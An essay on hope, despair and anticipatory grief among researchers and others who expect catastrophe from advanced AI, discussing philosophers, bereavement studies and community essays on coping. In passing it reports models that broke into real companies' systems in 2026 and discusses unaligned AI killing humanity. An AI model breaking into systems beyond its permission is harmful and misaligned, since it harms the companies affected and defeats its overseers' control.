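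Michael Milona and Katie Stockdale think Martin makes hope too reflective, since people often hope for things while believing they shouldn't. They compare hope to perception. A stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and a possibility can likewise feel encouraging to someone who thinks it shouldn't. On their account, despair is a kind of sadness in which a person feels that something has decisively defeated her reasons for pursuing an outcome she wants, and believes or feels that it won't happen. She can feel this against her own judgment, as in their example of a medical student at the top of the class, with supportive family and friends, who believes she will get through but still falls into despair when she thinks about the years ahead.

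If they are right, Owen can't stop despairing by deciding to, and there is little point in telling him to cheer up. His despair may not be a mistake, either. Darrel Moellendorf argues in *Hope and Reasons* that reasons can permit a person to hope but almost never require it, so two people with the same evidence could reasonably differ. According to the encyclopedia, he also thinks hoping for an outcome is rational only if its probability reaches some minimum, and he might doubt that 3% is high enough.

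Ruth and Owen may also be more alike than they seem. Milona and Stockdale think a person in despair can still feel drawn to what she has given up on, so part of her still hopes. Despair can also be specific. Owen might have despaired of alignment research while still hoping for a treaty. In that case, he would do better to change jobs than to work on his mood.

### How much bad news should change her mind

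Hope may explain why Ruth starts, but over the years she will see experiments fail and companies break promises. If she lowers her estimate each time, she may soon stop, but if she doesn't, she seems to be ignoring evidence.

Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul (2019), in *Grit*, think she has a third choice. They argue that people who abandon long, difficult goals often do so because they have stopped believing more effort will be enough, and weakness of will has little to do with it. A person who switched whenever an alternative looked more promising would rarely finish anything hard. Morton and Paul therefore think that committing to a goal can change how much evidence a person should require before she revises her expectations. A student choosing between English and physics can reasonably drop English after one disastrous essay, but once she has committed to physics, one bad exam should not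 be enough to make her quit.

They defend this double standard by pointing out that evidence about distant goals is usually inconclusive, so reasonable people can differ over how much of it they need before changing their minds. If several standards are equally good at finding the truth, a person may use the one that protects her from giving up too soon. She still has to notice the bad exam, study differently because of it, and keep count in case there are more. If enough accumulate, she should lower her expectations sharply.

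Suppose Ruth receives five independent pieces of bad news in a year, each 1.5 times as likely if humanity is going to fail as if it is going to succeed. Her odds that it will succeed start at 3 to 97, and each piece divides them by 1.5. If she revised her estimate every time, it would fall to 2.0%, 1.4%, 0.9%, 0.6% and finally 0.4%. With a higher threshold for revising, she might stay at 3% until the fifth piece and then drop straight to 0.4%, reaching the same belief with one bad day instead of five.

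Morton and Paul's argument can't justify Ruth raising her estimate from 3% to 30%, though. The higher threshold applies only to evidence that arrives after she commits herself, and everything she knew before still counts. Their example is an adult who has tried many times to run a mile in under ten minutes, has never managed it, and resolves to become a world-class runner. Her resolution doesn't justify hope, because the evidence against her was already overwhelming. They also say that no reasonable standard lets people ignore compelling evidence that success is "impossible or highly unlikely", and Ruth already thinks success is highly unlikely. Their argument is more useful to a colleague who puts the chance at 30% and has just had a terrible year.

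A high threshold would also make Ruth slower to respond to good news. Morton and Paul think this does little harm, because at worst she will work harder than she needs to. It could do more harm in AI safety, because if alignment turns out to be easier than she feared, as David Dalrymple came to believe, she might spend years on it when her work was needed more on another problem.

They also say that people with little to fall back on should stay alert to failure even after committing themselves. A poor student who persists with a class and fails it may lose his funding and have to leave college, while a richer one can take it again. A researcher who is short of time is in a similar position. If Ruth expects superintelligence in five years, two years is too long to spend finding out that her method is a dead end.

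Someone who isn't committed to Ruth's method doesn't share her reason to be slow to give up on it, so it would make sense for an outsider to decide whether to fund it again. Likewise, when Ruth briefs a government on the risk, she should give the estimate an uninvolved observer would give.

*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that Morton and Paul don't make clear how a person's thinking before she makes a commitment fits with her thinking afterwards. Suppose Ruth sees an experiment fail the day before she accepts a job, and concludes that the approach isn't worth pursuing. If she had seen the same result just after accepting, she would have carried on. It is odd for the date to matter so much. Morton and Paul can reply that her commitment has changed what she would lose by quitting too early, but that is a better reason to keep working than to keep believing in the approach.

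Morton and Paul object that Pettit in effect asks people to keep "two sets of books", one for what they believe and one for what they act on. They compare devoting years to an unlikely goal on this basis to climbing a ladder one believes is unsound. They think acting on hope makes more sense when there is no good alternative, as for a patient or a prisoner. Ruth could take another job, but humanity can't move to another planet. In a footnote, Morton and Paul also mention the argument that acting on an improbable assumption can be rational if being right would matter enough. They set it aside because it would apply only when someone values success at her goal far more than success at anything else she could do. People who accept the expected-value argument think AI risk is such a case.

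### Believing something because one has decided it

In *Belief and Difficult Action*, Berislav Marušić asks what people should believe when they decide or promise to do something hard. Suppose half of the people who resolve to quit smoking fail. A smoker who believes he will succeed seems to be ignoring the evidence, but if he thinks he has only a 50% chance, it is hard to see how he can sincerely promise his wife that he will quit.

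As Morton and Paul explain it, Marušić's answer is that the smoker may believe he will succeed because whether he does is up to him. He should treat the failure rate as a warning that he will need to prepare, but he shouldn't use it to predict his own behaviour. An action is up to a person, in this sense, if he will succeed at it as long as he keeps trying. This can be true of a difficult action but not of an impossible one. In an interview, 3:16 AM's *Evidence agency and bad faith*, Marušić says that people who give in to temptation do so freely.

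Ruth can use this argument for some of her beliefs. Even if half the people who start jobs like hers leave within five years, she may say that she will still be there, provided she has made up her mind to stay and only her own decision is likely to stop her. She can also believe that she will publish her results even if they embarrass her. But she can't believe on these grounds that humanity will survive, because it could be lost however hard she tries. Morton and Paul would add that even getting a PhD isn't clearly up to the student, who can't know at the outset whether her ability and circumstances will allow it.

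Ruth doesn't need that belief to be serious about her work. The paper *Hope* argues that a person can seriously decide to do something while only hoping, not believing, that she will do it. Morton and Paul likewise require only that a person think success is possible before she commits herself. On either view, Ruth can sincerely say she is trying to prevent a catastrophe she expects to happen.

She might object that survival is up to all of us together, since nobody would build a dangerous system if everyone decided not to. But no one can decide for everyone, and Ruth has to predict what other people will do from how they behave. A company's long record of broken promises is evidence about whether it will keep the next one, even if its executives are entitled to say that this time they have really decided.

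Small groups can get closer to a shared decision. Pettit thinks they do it by publicly agreeing to act as if all the members will do their part and the result will follow. They break up when members fall back on their private doubts. A team of ten might finish a difficult safety test this way. Governments negotiating a limit on AI development have the same problem on a larger scale, since each has little reason to hold back unless it expects the others to. But acting on that assumption is risky for a government, because it may fall behind its rivals if it complies alone, so it would be wise to ask for inspections as well.

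Morton and Paul leave open whether someone close to a person may share her resistance to discouraging evidence. If so, Ruth could give a colleague the benefit of the doubt after a failed experiment. She has no such reason to be generous when forecasting what a company she has never worked with will do. Nietzsche thought people were entitled to hope for a new social order only if they believed they had more strength of heart and head than the representatives of the old one. He added that they usually overestimated themselves.

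### Whether hope helps people persist

Pettit's argument depends on the psychological claim that people with low expectations lose heart and people who hope do better. His evidence for this is thin; he describes the belief that hopeful patients cope better with illness as common lore, "however anecdotal".

Morton and Paul cite an experiment by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker that supports part of the claim. Men usually do better than women on tests of spatial reasoning, but the difference effectively disappeared when Estes and Felker required everyone to answer every question. This suggests that some women had been skipping questions they could have answered because they weren't confident enough to try. This resembles Pettit's example of a person who wastes a real chance because of low expectations. But the scores changed without anyone having to become more hopeful. A deadline that forces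 Ruth to test an idea she thinks won't work might help her as much as hope would.

Studies of grit, which cover longer periods, have found that people who score highly on perseverance questionnaires are more likely to complete initial training at the West Point military academy and do better in the National Spelling Bee. Morton and Paul note that a 2017 meta-analysis gave reasons to doubt how large the effect is. High scorers may also differ from low scorers in many other ways, and some may persist because they correctly expect to succeed.

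Psychologists who measure hope directly often use scales developed by Charles Snyder, who defined hope as a sense that one can reach one's goals and has ways to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts about whether hope in Snyder's sense differs enough from optimism. Ruth hopes in Martin's sense, but she might get a low score because she sees no promising route to success. A link between high scores and achievement would therefore be weak evidence about people who hope against the odds.

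It is hard to apply any of this to professional researchers. A cadet knows what he must do to finish his training, and a child who studies more words will usually spell better. An alignment researcher can work hard for years in the wrong direction, so her persistence may be a poor measure of what she achieves. She also has a salary, colleagues and deadlines to keep her going when she loses hope. Stories about people who succeeded after many setbacks don't help much either. Most successful novelists have had many rejections, as Morton and Paul point out, but far more writers with as many rejections never succeed.

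A fair experiment would take researchers who already agree about the odds, encourage a random half of them to hope, and follow them all for several years. It would have to measure the quality of their work and the accuracy of their forecasts as well as how long they worked. If the hopeful group worked longer but overestimated its results, the field might be no better off.

Bovens also thinks hope might be useful because it stops people from turning down good gambles. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused a single bet but said he would take a hundred, since he would then be almost certain to come out ahead. Bovens thinks people should accept good single bets too, because life contains so many of them. He thinks hope helps people do this by drawing their attention to what they could win.

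If a field tries 30 independent research ideas, each with a 3% chance of working, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will work. A researcher who looked only at her own idea might have given up. The ideas may all share a flaw, which would make trying 30 much less helpful, and humanity's survival is a single bet that nobody can repeat. Even so, a researcher can be more hopeful about next month's experiment than about the future of the world.

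### Comfort in a small chance

Some recent appeals to hope in AI safety try to broaden what counts as success. In November 2026 Seru wrote that AI had a good chance of surpassing top human experts within three years without being aligned in the way researchers want, and that she expected no meaningful pause. Many people had told her this would mean humanity had lost. She disagreed because she thought people might still live well alongside such systems, which, she wrote, "by some stroke of grace" already want good outcomes for people in many circumstances.

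Suppose Ruth's 3% covers only worlds where researchers solve alignment. If she also sees a 10% chance that unaligned systems would treat people well, her total rises to

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.10 = 0.127, or about 13%.

Seru has become four times as hopeful without changing her mind about alignment. But the whole increase comes from the 10%, and she gives little argument for a figure of that size. The models that broke into real companies' systems in 2026 are a reason to keep it low. Her practical advice is easier to accept than her forecast. Besides honesty towards models, she wants people to avoid treating them in ways that would be agony for a person in their position. Avoiding such treatment takes fairly little effort, so even a small chance that it matters might be reason enough to do it.

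Bloom, whose own estimate is close to Ruth's, refuses in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* to find hope in the thought that "there's a chance". He believes humanity is in danger largely because too many people believe whatever is pleasant and convenient, and he doesn't want to join them. He worries in particular about people who say the chance is 3% but feel that it's much higher. He recalls Yudkowsky claiming that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70% chance of working. If that were true, Ruth's hard work would suggest that she was fooling herself.

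The 70% figure is only Bloom's memory of an online remark, and it is hard to reconcile with patients like Bess. Bloom isn't sure how common the problem is, but he thinks it counts in favour of dignity points, since a researcher might honestly give herself a 70% chance of earning one but could never honestly put the chance of survival that high.

Bloom himself has hope in Martin's sense. He wants humanity to survive, thinks it possible and tries to put people in a position to benefit from unexpected luck, which he calls "creating space for miracles". He objects only to using the small chance of survival to avoid facing the large chance that humanity won't survive. One commenter replied that people need hope to get through each day, citing Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who survived the Nazi concentration camps. Bloom could accept that as long as the hope didn't change what he believed or stop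 him from thinking about the danger.

People can't easily check their own feelings for wishful thinking, but Bovens's account of it suggests where to look. Hoping to jump across a creek may help a person clear it, and people wrongly conclude that hope also helps with things they can't affect, such as the weather on the day of a picnic. Ruth's hope may improve her experiments, but it can't improve the judgment of an executive who has never heard of her. If she becomes more confident about the executive whenever her work goes well, she has started to believe what she wants to believe.

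Owen should be suspicious of his own pessimism too. Bloom notices a temptation to raise his own p(doom), because certainty is easier to bear than doubt and bad news hurts less when he has no hope to lose. William James asked what proof there was that being fooled by hope is worse than being fooled by fear. If Owen has stopped reading new alignment papers because he can't stand another disappointment, he is avoiding evidence, just like an optimist who ignores bad news.

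## Grief for a loss that has not happened

A person can hope that humanity survives and still grieve because she expects that it won't. Psychologists call grief over an expected loss "anticipatory grief". The psychiatrist Erich Lindemann introduced the term in 1944. One of his examples was a soldier who came home from the front to find that his wife no longer loved him and wanted a divorce. Lindemann thought she had expected his death so firmly that she had already mourned him and learned to live without him.

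The term now mostly describes the families of people with terminal illnesses. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Bloom writes that expecting doom feels to him like loving someone who has an uncertain but small number of years to live. In his analogy, he and everyone he has ever loved have the illness, and no known treatment works, though he might conceivably find or invent an experimental one.

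### What people expect to lose

Bloom is grieving partly for a much longer life than most people expect. He grew up believing in an immortal soul, and after losing his faith he soon came to think that technology could let people live for thousands of years. In the past few years he has started to feel that he will probably die. He can't console himself that the people he cares about will carry on without him, because he expects them to die too.

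A commenter asked whether that long future had ever been a real prospect. If companies and governments were always likely to let AI cause extinction, what Bloom grieves for "was only ever a mirage". Bloom replied that people may have been doomed all along without yet having good reason to believe it, and that he had more hope when he thought there was more time. Even if the commenter is right, the grief isn't a mistake. Parents who learn that their baby has a fatal genetic condition mourn the adult they had imagined, even though the baby was never going to grow up.

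Children appear in most of these accounts. Bloom became a father in 2024 and doesn't know whether his daughter will reach adolescence. His wife wrote to the baby that they could at least offer her a good childhood. Hutchinson (2026), in *Feelings about the end of the world*, writes that the worst thing about extinction would be the loss of everything good that might have happened over trillions of years, but that her feelings are mostly about her son. Hutchinson took it hard when a friend's spouse was diagnosed with a condition that had a 1% chance of being fatal. She isn't confident that humanity has even a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI.

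Another friend comforted her by pointing out that AI could lengthen her son's life enormously if things go well, so that on average it will give him more years than it takes away. Jurkovic (2025), in *Mourning a life without AI*, makes the same calculation about himself and is not comforted. He thinks AI will more likely than not have killed everyone within 20 years, but also sees some chance of a utopia in which people live for billions of years. He imagines a button that would kill him with a probability of 60% and send him to that utopia with a probability of 15%. Even if the utopia lasted only a billion years, pressing the button would be worth

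0.15 × 1,000,000,000 = 150 million years of life

on average. He would still be very scared to press it.

Jurkovic had also hoped to raise a family in a world like the present one, and he expects to lose that future even if AI kills nobody, because he expects AI to transform the world. He looked at his only pair of winter boots and thought he would probably never buy another. A good enough simulation might let him live out that life, but he doesn't want it. He wouldn't be raising anyone if the simulated children had no feelings, and if they did, he would be making them live in a worse world than necessary to satisfy his fantasy.

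Younger people have had less time to form such plans. Mahajan (2025), in *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse*, describes months when he would look at a leaf or a building and cry because he didn't want the world that contained it to end. He wonders whether his youngest cousin will finish high school. In the comments he added that he was happy most days but grieved more than the median person. A 15-year-old replied that it was bizarre to read people in their twenties and thirties worrying about those decades when even a normal time at high school seemed doubtful.

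Some of this feeling may just come with being young. One reader in their mid-thirties partly agreed with Mahajan but also thought that being twenty had felt like this anyway. Several older readers remembered expecting a nuclear war. Bloom had assumed that people who grew up amid rapid change would find it normal, but the essay made him doubt it.

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, had to question his belief that his work did good. A BBC headline in May 2023 reported that he felt "lost" over it. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he denies ever saying that and describes a more specific difficulty. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on losing control of AI and understood the argument, but he still felt good about his research because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. After ChatGPT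 and GPT-4 came out, he cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and had to ask whether he had been contributing to a catastrophe.

Bengio thinks the pain of that question stops other researchers from accepting the risk. Most people want to see themselves as good, and this self-image gives them energy for their work. It hurts to hear an argument that threatens it, so they look for a reassuring reply or think about something else. He did this himself for years. Even now, though he constantly thinks about his small grandchild, he sometimes wishes he could dismiss the subject.

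Bengio's account of his own mind is believable, but it doesn't prove that people who still dismiss the risk are wrong. A safety researcher whose self-respect depends on the danger being real has a motive to exaggerate it. Bengio acknowledges this and asks people on both sides, including himself, to examine the feelings behind their certainty.

The gap he describes between understanding an argument and feeling its force also affects people who work on AI safety. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone at a safety organisation who used to put p(doom) at 5% to 15% without really believing it. One of Hutchinson's friends felt the danger only after talking to someone who was upset by it and had a similar family. People can therefore begin to grieve suddenly, even if their estimate of the risk has not changed for years.

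Others mourn work they never got to do. *Requiem for the hopes of a pre-AI world* describes years of living in shared houses and taking as little paid work as possible to leave time for ambitious projects. One was a national movement for life extension, which better-connected people took over and then wasted. Nobody would back the others. Powerful AI may now remove the chance to make up for those disappointments, though it didn't cause them.

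### Where the comparison with a dying relative breaks down

The family of a dying patient usually knows how the illness will end. People who fear AI don't, and most of them think humanity has a fair chance. For someone who puts p(doom) at 20%, a better comparison is a child with a dangerous illness who will probably recover. Her parents would mostly feel intense fear, though on bad days they might imagine life without her. Grief is a better word for what Bloom feels, because he would be surprised if humanity survived.

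People also disagree about the odds. *An appeal to people who are smarter than me* describes an English literature graduate who spends every free moment looking up experts' forecasts. Some expect everyone to die in three years, others in ten, and others see nothing to worry about, which is like having "diagnoses from about 30 different doctors". A commenter told Jurkovic that there was a 1% chance of anyone building a superintelligence within 20 years and a 5% chance that it would then kill everyone within a century, or 1 in 2,000 overall. She thought he could very probably raise a family if he wanted one, and that what he called a loss was therefore a choice.

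Kenneth Doka, who studies bereavement, uses "disenfranchised grief" for grief that other people don't recognise, such as that of a dead man's secret lover. Grief over AI is often like this. Hutchinson knows people who feel isolated because nobody around them expects any upheaval, and Mahajan writes that he is incredibly lonely. Unlike the lover's loss, though, the loss they fear hasn't happened, and people who doubt that AI will kill everyone may well be right. A friend who doubts it can still be kind by taking the distress seriously, without pretending to share the forecast.

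Everyone would suffer the loss together. Hutchinson finds the thought of her husband's death slightly less painful if she imagines dying with him, but this doesn't help when she thinks about her son. Bereaved people usually get help from others whose lives have not changed. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to comfort or remember anyone. People who expect this can comfort one another now, and sometimes do at winter gatherings.

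The most important difference is that people may still be able to prevent the loss. Relatives of a dying patient can agree to stop treatment and say goodbye, and if the doctors are right, they lose very little. Saying goodbye to humanity too early could make its survival less likely. *Have we already lost?* (2026) considers whether people in AI safety have passed the point after which doom is likely and out of their hands, and concludes that they have not, although the question has come to feel unavoidable. Someone who decided too soon that they had might become like the wife in Lindemann's example, who was so used to the loss that she no longer wanted what she could still have had.

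In an essay on living with the atomic bomb, C. S. Lewis wrote that if the bomb came, people should be working, bathing the children or playing darts rather than huddling in fear. People who worry about AI often quote this, and in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* Bloom agrees that they should go on doing such things. But he objects that Lewis treats the bomb as something nobody can affect, whereas voters can put pressure on governments and companies over AI. He also rejects Lewis's argument that the bomb would only bring forward deaths that were coming anyway, because he thinks every lost year matters.

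### Moving between the loss and the rest of life

Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut, two Dutch bereavement researchers, proposed the dual-process model of grief in 1999. They argued that a bereaved person faces two kinds of difficulty. A widow misses her husband and goes over his last days. She also has to manage the money, take over the jobs he used to do and get used to being single. On their account, someone who is coping well moves back and forth between the two, often within a single day, and sometimes takes a rest from both. Stroebe and Schut think some avoidance is useful, because nobody can grieve without a break. An older view held that people had to work through their grief and that avoiding it only delayed it.

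Many bereaved people recognise this description, but there is less evidence that the movement itself helps them. In a trial published in 2005 by Katherine Shear and her colleagues, 51% of people with severe and lasting grief responded to a therapy based partly on the model, compared with 28% of those given a standard therapy. The new therapy included exercises about the death and about the patient's plans, but it also borrowed techniques from trauma treatment, which may have made the difference. Dale Lund, Michael Caserta and their colleagues ran support groups for recently widowed people. Members of groups that covered both grief and practical problems did about as well as those in groups that covered grief alone.

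The people in these studies had already lost a spouse or other relative. Research on grief before a death gives little support to the idea that people can get their grieving done early. A 2016 review by Mette Nielsen and her colleagues found that carers who grieved intensely before a patient died tended to have more trouble afterwards. Being better prepared for the aftermath would not help someone who expects extinction, so the only question for her is whether grieving now helps her to live and work now.

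The model does fit how several people describe their feelings about AI. One of Hutchinson's friends compares it to crossing a very high glass bridge. He mostly looks ahead and everything seems normal, but when he looks down the vertigo is overwhelming. Sarah, a writer whose essay Bloom discusses in his review of other people's approaches, moves between a slow world of ordinary days and a fast one with only a few years left. She can stand the fast world for minutes or hours before her mind returns to the slow one. She thinks people should work on AI risk in the fast world but shouldn't live there, though she admits the slow one is a form of denial.

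Bloom is unsure about this, but he thinks it is healthy to put painful feelings aside for an afternoon and unhealthy to try to avoid them altogether. The difference is hard to see from outside, because a researcher on a picnic looks the same in either case. A better test might be whether she can read bad news the next morning and change her plans in response, which would suggest that she was resting rather than avoiding her feelings.

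Unlike a widow, who turns from her loss to a life she can rebuild without her husband, someone who fears AI turns to the things she expects to lose. Playing with her child may therefore comfort her one day and upset her the next.

Climate scientists have faced a similar problem for longer. Ashlee Cunsolo and Neville Ellis use "ecological grief" for grief over environmental losses that people have experienced or expect. In 2021 the journal Nature surveyed scientists who had written a report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and more than 60% of the 92 who replied said they felt anxiety, grief or other distress about the climate. Lesley Head and Theresa Harada interviewed a small group of Australian climate scientists, who coped by stressing their objectivity, joking, suppressing their feelings and switching off after work. Head and Harada thought this emotional distance helped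 the scientists carry on.

Those scientists were grieving damage they could observe. A marine biologist can dive on a reef that has already died, and her colleagues will agree about what killed it. People who grieve over AI are mostly responding to arguments and forecasts, so they are more likely to wonder whether they are grieving over nothing. Even so, the climate research suggests that people can know a great deal about a danger and keep working on it without feeling its full weight every day.

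### Letting the feeling in

Most advice on coping with grief about AI comes from people who chose to describe what they did themselves, mostly for readers who shared their fears. People who felt very little, or who broke down and left, had less reason to publish. Someone who felt better after trying a method might have felt better without it. These accounts can suggest things to try, but they are not evidence of what works.

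Bloom's method is acceptance, which means letting himself have painful feelings without fighting them. He adapted it from acceptance and commitment therapy and similar treatments. He starts by noticing the urge to escape a feeling and pausing before he acts on it. He then reminds himself that almost any feeling is tolerable, and that he can have several at once. When he stops struggling, the dread often recedes for a while and he can enjoy a meal or a drive. Finally, he returns to whatever he values. In his guide he insists that he is accepting his feelings and not the state of the world, which he still wants to change.

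He also has rules about how people may try to feel better. They can correct a false belief or improve the situation, but they shouldn't talk themselves into a more pleasant belief or constantly distract themselves to avoid thinking about the danger. He accepts gratitude lists because they add good things to a person's picture of her life without hiding the bad ones.

Gretta Duleba worked as a therapist before joining MIRI. In a speech, *For every ailment under the sun*, she sorts problems into those people can control and those they can't, and puts existential risk mostly in the second group. She thinks people often respond to such problems by becoming rigid, angry or depressed. She advises them to set aside time for grief, feel it fully, put it away and come back to it later. When she thinks that her three children's lives might be cut short, the pain is so sharp that she can hardly breathe.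 But she has noticed that the feeling peaks and then fades, because her body can't keep it up for long, and that her children are still there afterward.

Acceptance and commitment therapy has been tested more thoroughly than anything else in these essays. Jacqueline A-Tjak and her colleagues pooled 39 randomised trials in 2015 and found that it worked better than waiting lists, placebos and usual care, and about as well as established treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. The patients had problems such as anxiety, depression and addiction, and they had a therapist, whereas most people who follow Bloom's advice will have only an essay to guide them.

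Hutchinson disagrees with him about how much to look at a possible loss. She fears that if she stares too hard at the possibility of her son's death, she will break. She still wants to know how likely the various dangers are, but she thinks she has a duty to help improve the world, not to feel its sadness. She compares this to measuring the sun's brightness with instruments instead of going blind by looking at it.

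Research on bereavement gives her some support. George Bonanno and his colleagues followed about 200 older Americans from before their spouse died until 18 months afterwards. Nearly half had little depression at any stage, so many people evidently manage without long periods of intense grief. But Hutchinson's approach depends on whether she can trust her instruments. If she always chose the forecasts that hurt least, she would be doing what Bloom warns against.

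A commenter on Bloom's guide worried that people who think everyone else underestimates the danger may feel obliged to keep it in mind for as many hours a day as possible, much as someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder repeats a ritual. The commenter suggested spending a few minutes in private imagining that p(doom) is close to zero. Bloom had already admitted that he probably thinks about the danger more than is good for him. He recommends a related treatment, exposure and response prevention, for people who can't think about anything else.

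He also warns that expecting doom can make a person depressed, which in turn makes all her predictions gloomier. She can accept the depression as a feeling without treating it as evidence about AI. It would be sensible to write down an estimate of the risk on an ordinary day and compare it with one from a bad week. If the estimate has doubled and there has been no relevant news, the one from the bad week is probably less reliable.

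Duleba's sorting of problems also leaves it unclear whether a very small contribution counts as control. One researcher's share of reducing the risk might be 2 in a million, as in the earlier example, and people who want relief have a reason to say that this doesn't count. Duleba tells listeners they may put their effort into something unrelated to AI and that it "absolutely still counts". That is kind advice for a frightened person with no way to help, but someone with useful skills could take it as an excuse.

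### Peace without hope

Johannes Mayer wants to go further than acceptance. In the passages Bloom's review quotes, he describes being at peace while thinking about an unpreventable doom and still working hard against it. He says he managed this by no longer wanting the sense of doom to go away or "grasping for straws of hope". Without distracting himself or adopting an easier goal, he gave up only the emotional craving for a better outcome and kept reasoning about which actions would help most. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a 2023 list of resources, describes a similar ideal of staying okay even if the probability of solving alignment drops to zero.

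Mayer points out that people enjoy computer games in which the enemy always wins in the end. He also describes a strategy game against another player in which he had lost nearly everything and could build only boxes of dirt. He kept defending his base, and when his opponent grew careless, he slowly pushed forward with the dirt and won. The story illustrates persistence, but it can't show that people would work hard at something truly futile, because victory was possible the whole time.

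Bloom isn't sure he wants this kind of peace. He would like to be at peace with his feelings, but the world is in trouble and it seems right to him to feel bad about that. He also points out that a person who stops fighting her dread in order to make it go away is still fighting it, though he finds that this sometimes works anyway. Another of Mayer's readers argued that anger can be healthier than calm, especially for a parent, and that the public may not believe a warning from someone who seems untroubled. But anger makes people worse at judging evidence.

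Mayer admits that he hasn't explained how to do any of this. He thinks it is related to meditation and says that he might feel different soon.

### Keeping grimness for the task at hand

Soares thinks many people carry a kind of internal gauge of how grim things are, and feel they ought to set it to match the state of the world. When they hear about an earthquake, they turn it up, then feel guilty when it slips back down. He thinks this can't work because the gauge has perhaps a dozen settings, too few for a world of billions of people, so an accurate one would be stuck at the maximum.

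He would let only his immediate situation determine how grim he feels. A researcher should become grim when hard work needs her full concentration, and relax when she has a chance to rest. She can feel cold determination about the state of the world in the morning and enjoy a picnic in the afternoon.

Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the psychology researcher Spencer Greenberg, similarly describes fear as an alarm that prompts short bursts of drastic action, and says people can't live productively in that state. So someone who feels calm hasn't necessarily failed to understand the danger.

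However, a person could separate her mood from the world too well. Bengio understood the argument about losing control of AI for years before he did much about it, and feelings helped change his mind. If bad news never affects a researcher's mood, she needs another way to notice that her plans are out of date. She could review them every few months and after any major event, whether or not she feels worried.

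### Whether the fear comes from AI

Valentine, a writer on LessWrong, argues that much of the terror about AI is really about something else, often an older pain. Bloom quotes him as saying that a person is "not perceiving reality accurately" if her body is preparing for an emergency when her survival doesn't depend on what she does in the next few minutes. In his view, thinking hard about AI distracts her from that older pain, as drink might, so she keeps doing it and stays frightened. He accepts that AI may be dangerous, but he thinks people should deal with this habit before they try to help.

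His method is to interrupt the habit many times a day. When frightening thoughts about AI return, the person pauses, feels her feet or her breathing for a few seconds, and goes on with what she was doing. He advises doing this gently, without trying to face all the fear at once. Several readers recognised themselves in his description and thought the advice would have helped them. Others said that their experience was nothing like that and that they still expected AI to wipe out humanity.

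One reader tested the claim about minutes with an example. A man is locked in a room without water, and the door has a five-digit combination lock. At one second per attempt, trying all 100,000 combinations would take almost 28 hours. His life doesn't depend on the next few minutes, but he would be right to treat the situation as urgent. Another reader replied that a pounding heart still wouldn't help him turn the dial. Both readers can be right, since the man should start now and stay calm. Valentine's exercise might help him stay calm.

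The order of the steps is harder to defend. Bloom liked the practical advice but doubted that people must overcome their fear before doing anything useful. One commenter thought that people still struggling with their emotions had done nearly all the important work in history. Trying to heal first can also become a way to avoid ever starting. Valentine tells readers that their need for an answer about AI comes from the addiction, which makes his view very hard to argue against. A critic noted that the same reasoning could be used to tell a devoted baseball fan to stop caring about the team.

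### Deciding not to go mad

In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky gives three reasons why he has stayed sane. The first two bear on grief. One is a matter of taste. As a fiction writer, he considers a character who loses his mind as the world ends a cliché, and he doesn't want to write himself that way. The other is that the end of the world isn't about him. As a teenager he tried to speed up the creation of self-improving AI. He now regards this as a mistake and changed how he thinks because of it, but he didn't display his remorse, since that would have made him the subject of the story again. Bengio's essay might seem to make Bengio the subject in this way, but he is trying to explain why his colleagues disagree as well as how he feels.

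The third is simply a decision to stay sane. Yudkowsky explains it by describing how he sometimes gets out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few seconds and uses the picture as an instruction to his body. It feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he doesn't have to deceive himself about how likely he is to get up. He thinks people who keep telling themselves that anyone would fall apart in their situation may be instructing themselves to fall apart. So he avoids picturing himself doing anything stupid or dramatic in response to the end seeming near.

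He expects almost nobody to be able to copy these methods, and he accepts that thinking clearly may not fix a problem with brain chemistry. Raymond Arnold, who had asked for the essay, said similar advice had helped him be less melodramatic. Another reader was simply anxious, not playing a role. He had been reading a book about existential risk in bed and sleeping badly, and didn't connect the two until his girlfriend did. He slept well again once he stopped, and changing that habit helped him more than a decision about his character would have.

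Kaj Sotala raised a more basic objection: Yudkowsky tells people what not to do but not how to live. A woman whose sense of purpose comes from leaving behind something that will outlast her may have no idea how to respond sensibly if she expects the world to end, even if she has firmly decided against a foolish response. The reply he received was "Stay still, die quietly", a minimal plan that she could replace as soon as she thought of a better one. This is better than doing harm, but it doesn't tell her how to spend her time. Another commenter suggested that she could see herself as contributing to something larger than herself that exists now, whether or not it lasts.

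### Living in the meantime

Bloom divides what people do into enjoying good things now and preparing for good things later. He thinks a high chance of doom should in theory shift the balance towards the present, but that most people need a certain amount of enjoyment whatever the odds. He also asks whether you would burn your last thousand dollars if a fire had already destroyed the other $999,000 of your million.

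He would also work less when success looks very unlikely than when the odds are about even. The same effort adds far less to a 1% chance of success than to a 50% chance, so giving up a holiday achieves less. People who are sure things are hopeless therefore have less reason to exhaust themselves than people who think humanity has an even chance, though those in despair often behave as if they had more.

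Duleba recommends choices that people would be glad of whether or not humanity survives. Duleba advises them to keep improving their own lives and the lives of those around them, rather than do all the hard work first and count on enjoying the results decades later. If humanity survives, they will still have what they built. This works well for friendships and hobbies, but some decisions turn out very differently depending on who is right about AI.

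Whether to have children is one such decision. A commenter on Jurkovic's essay thought it would be fine to have a child who might die at 10 or 20, and another pointed out that for most of history around half of all children died before 15. Someone who disagreed replied that those parents had at least expected their children to grow up. Another person would rather wait until the danger has passed, because they would find it unbearable to be unable to protect a small child, and because looking after one would leave less time for trying to reduce the danger. Methods of handling grief can't settle the question for anyone and can only make people less likely to decide in a panic.

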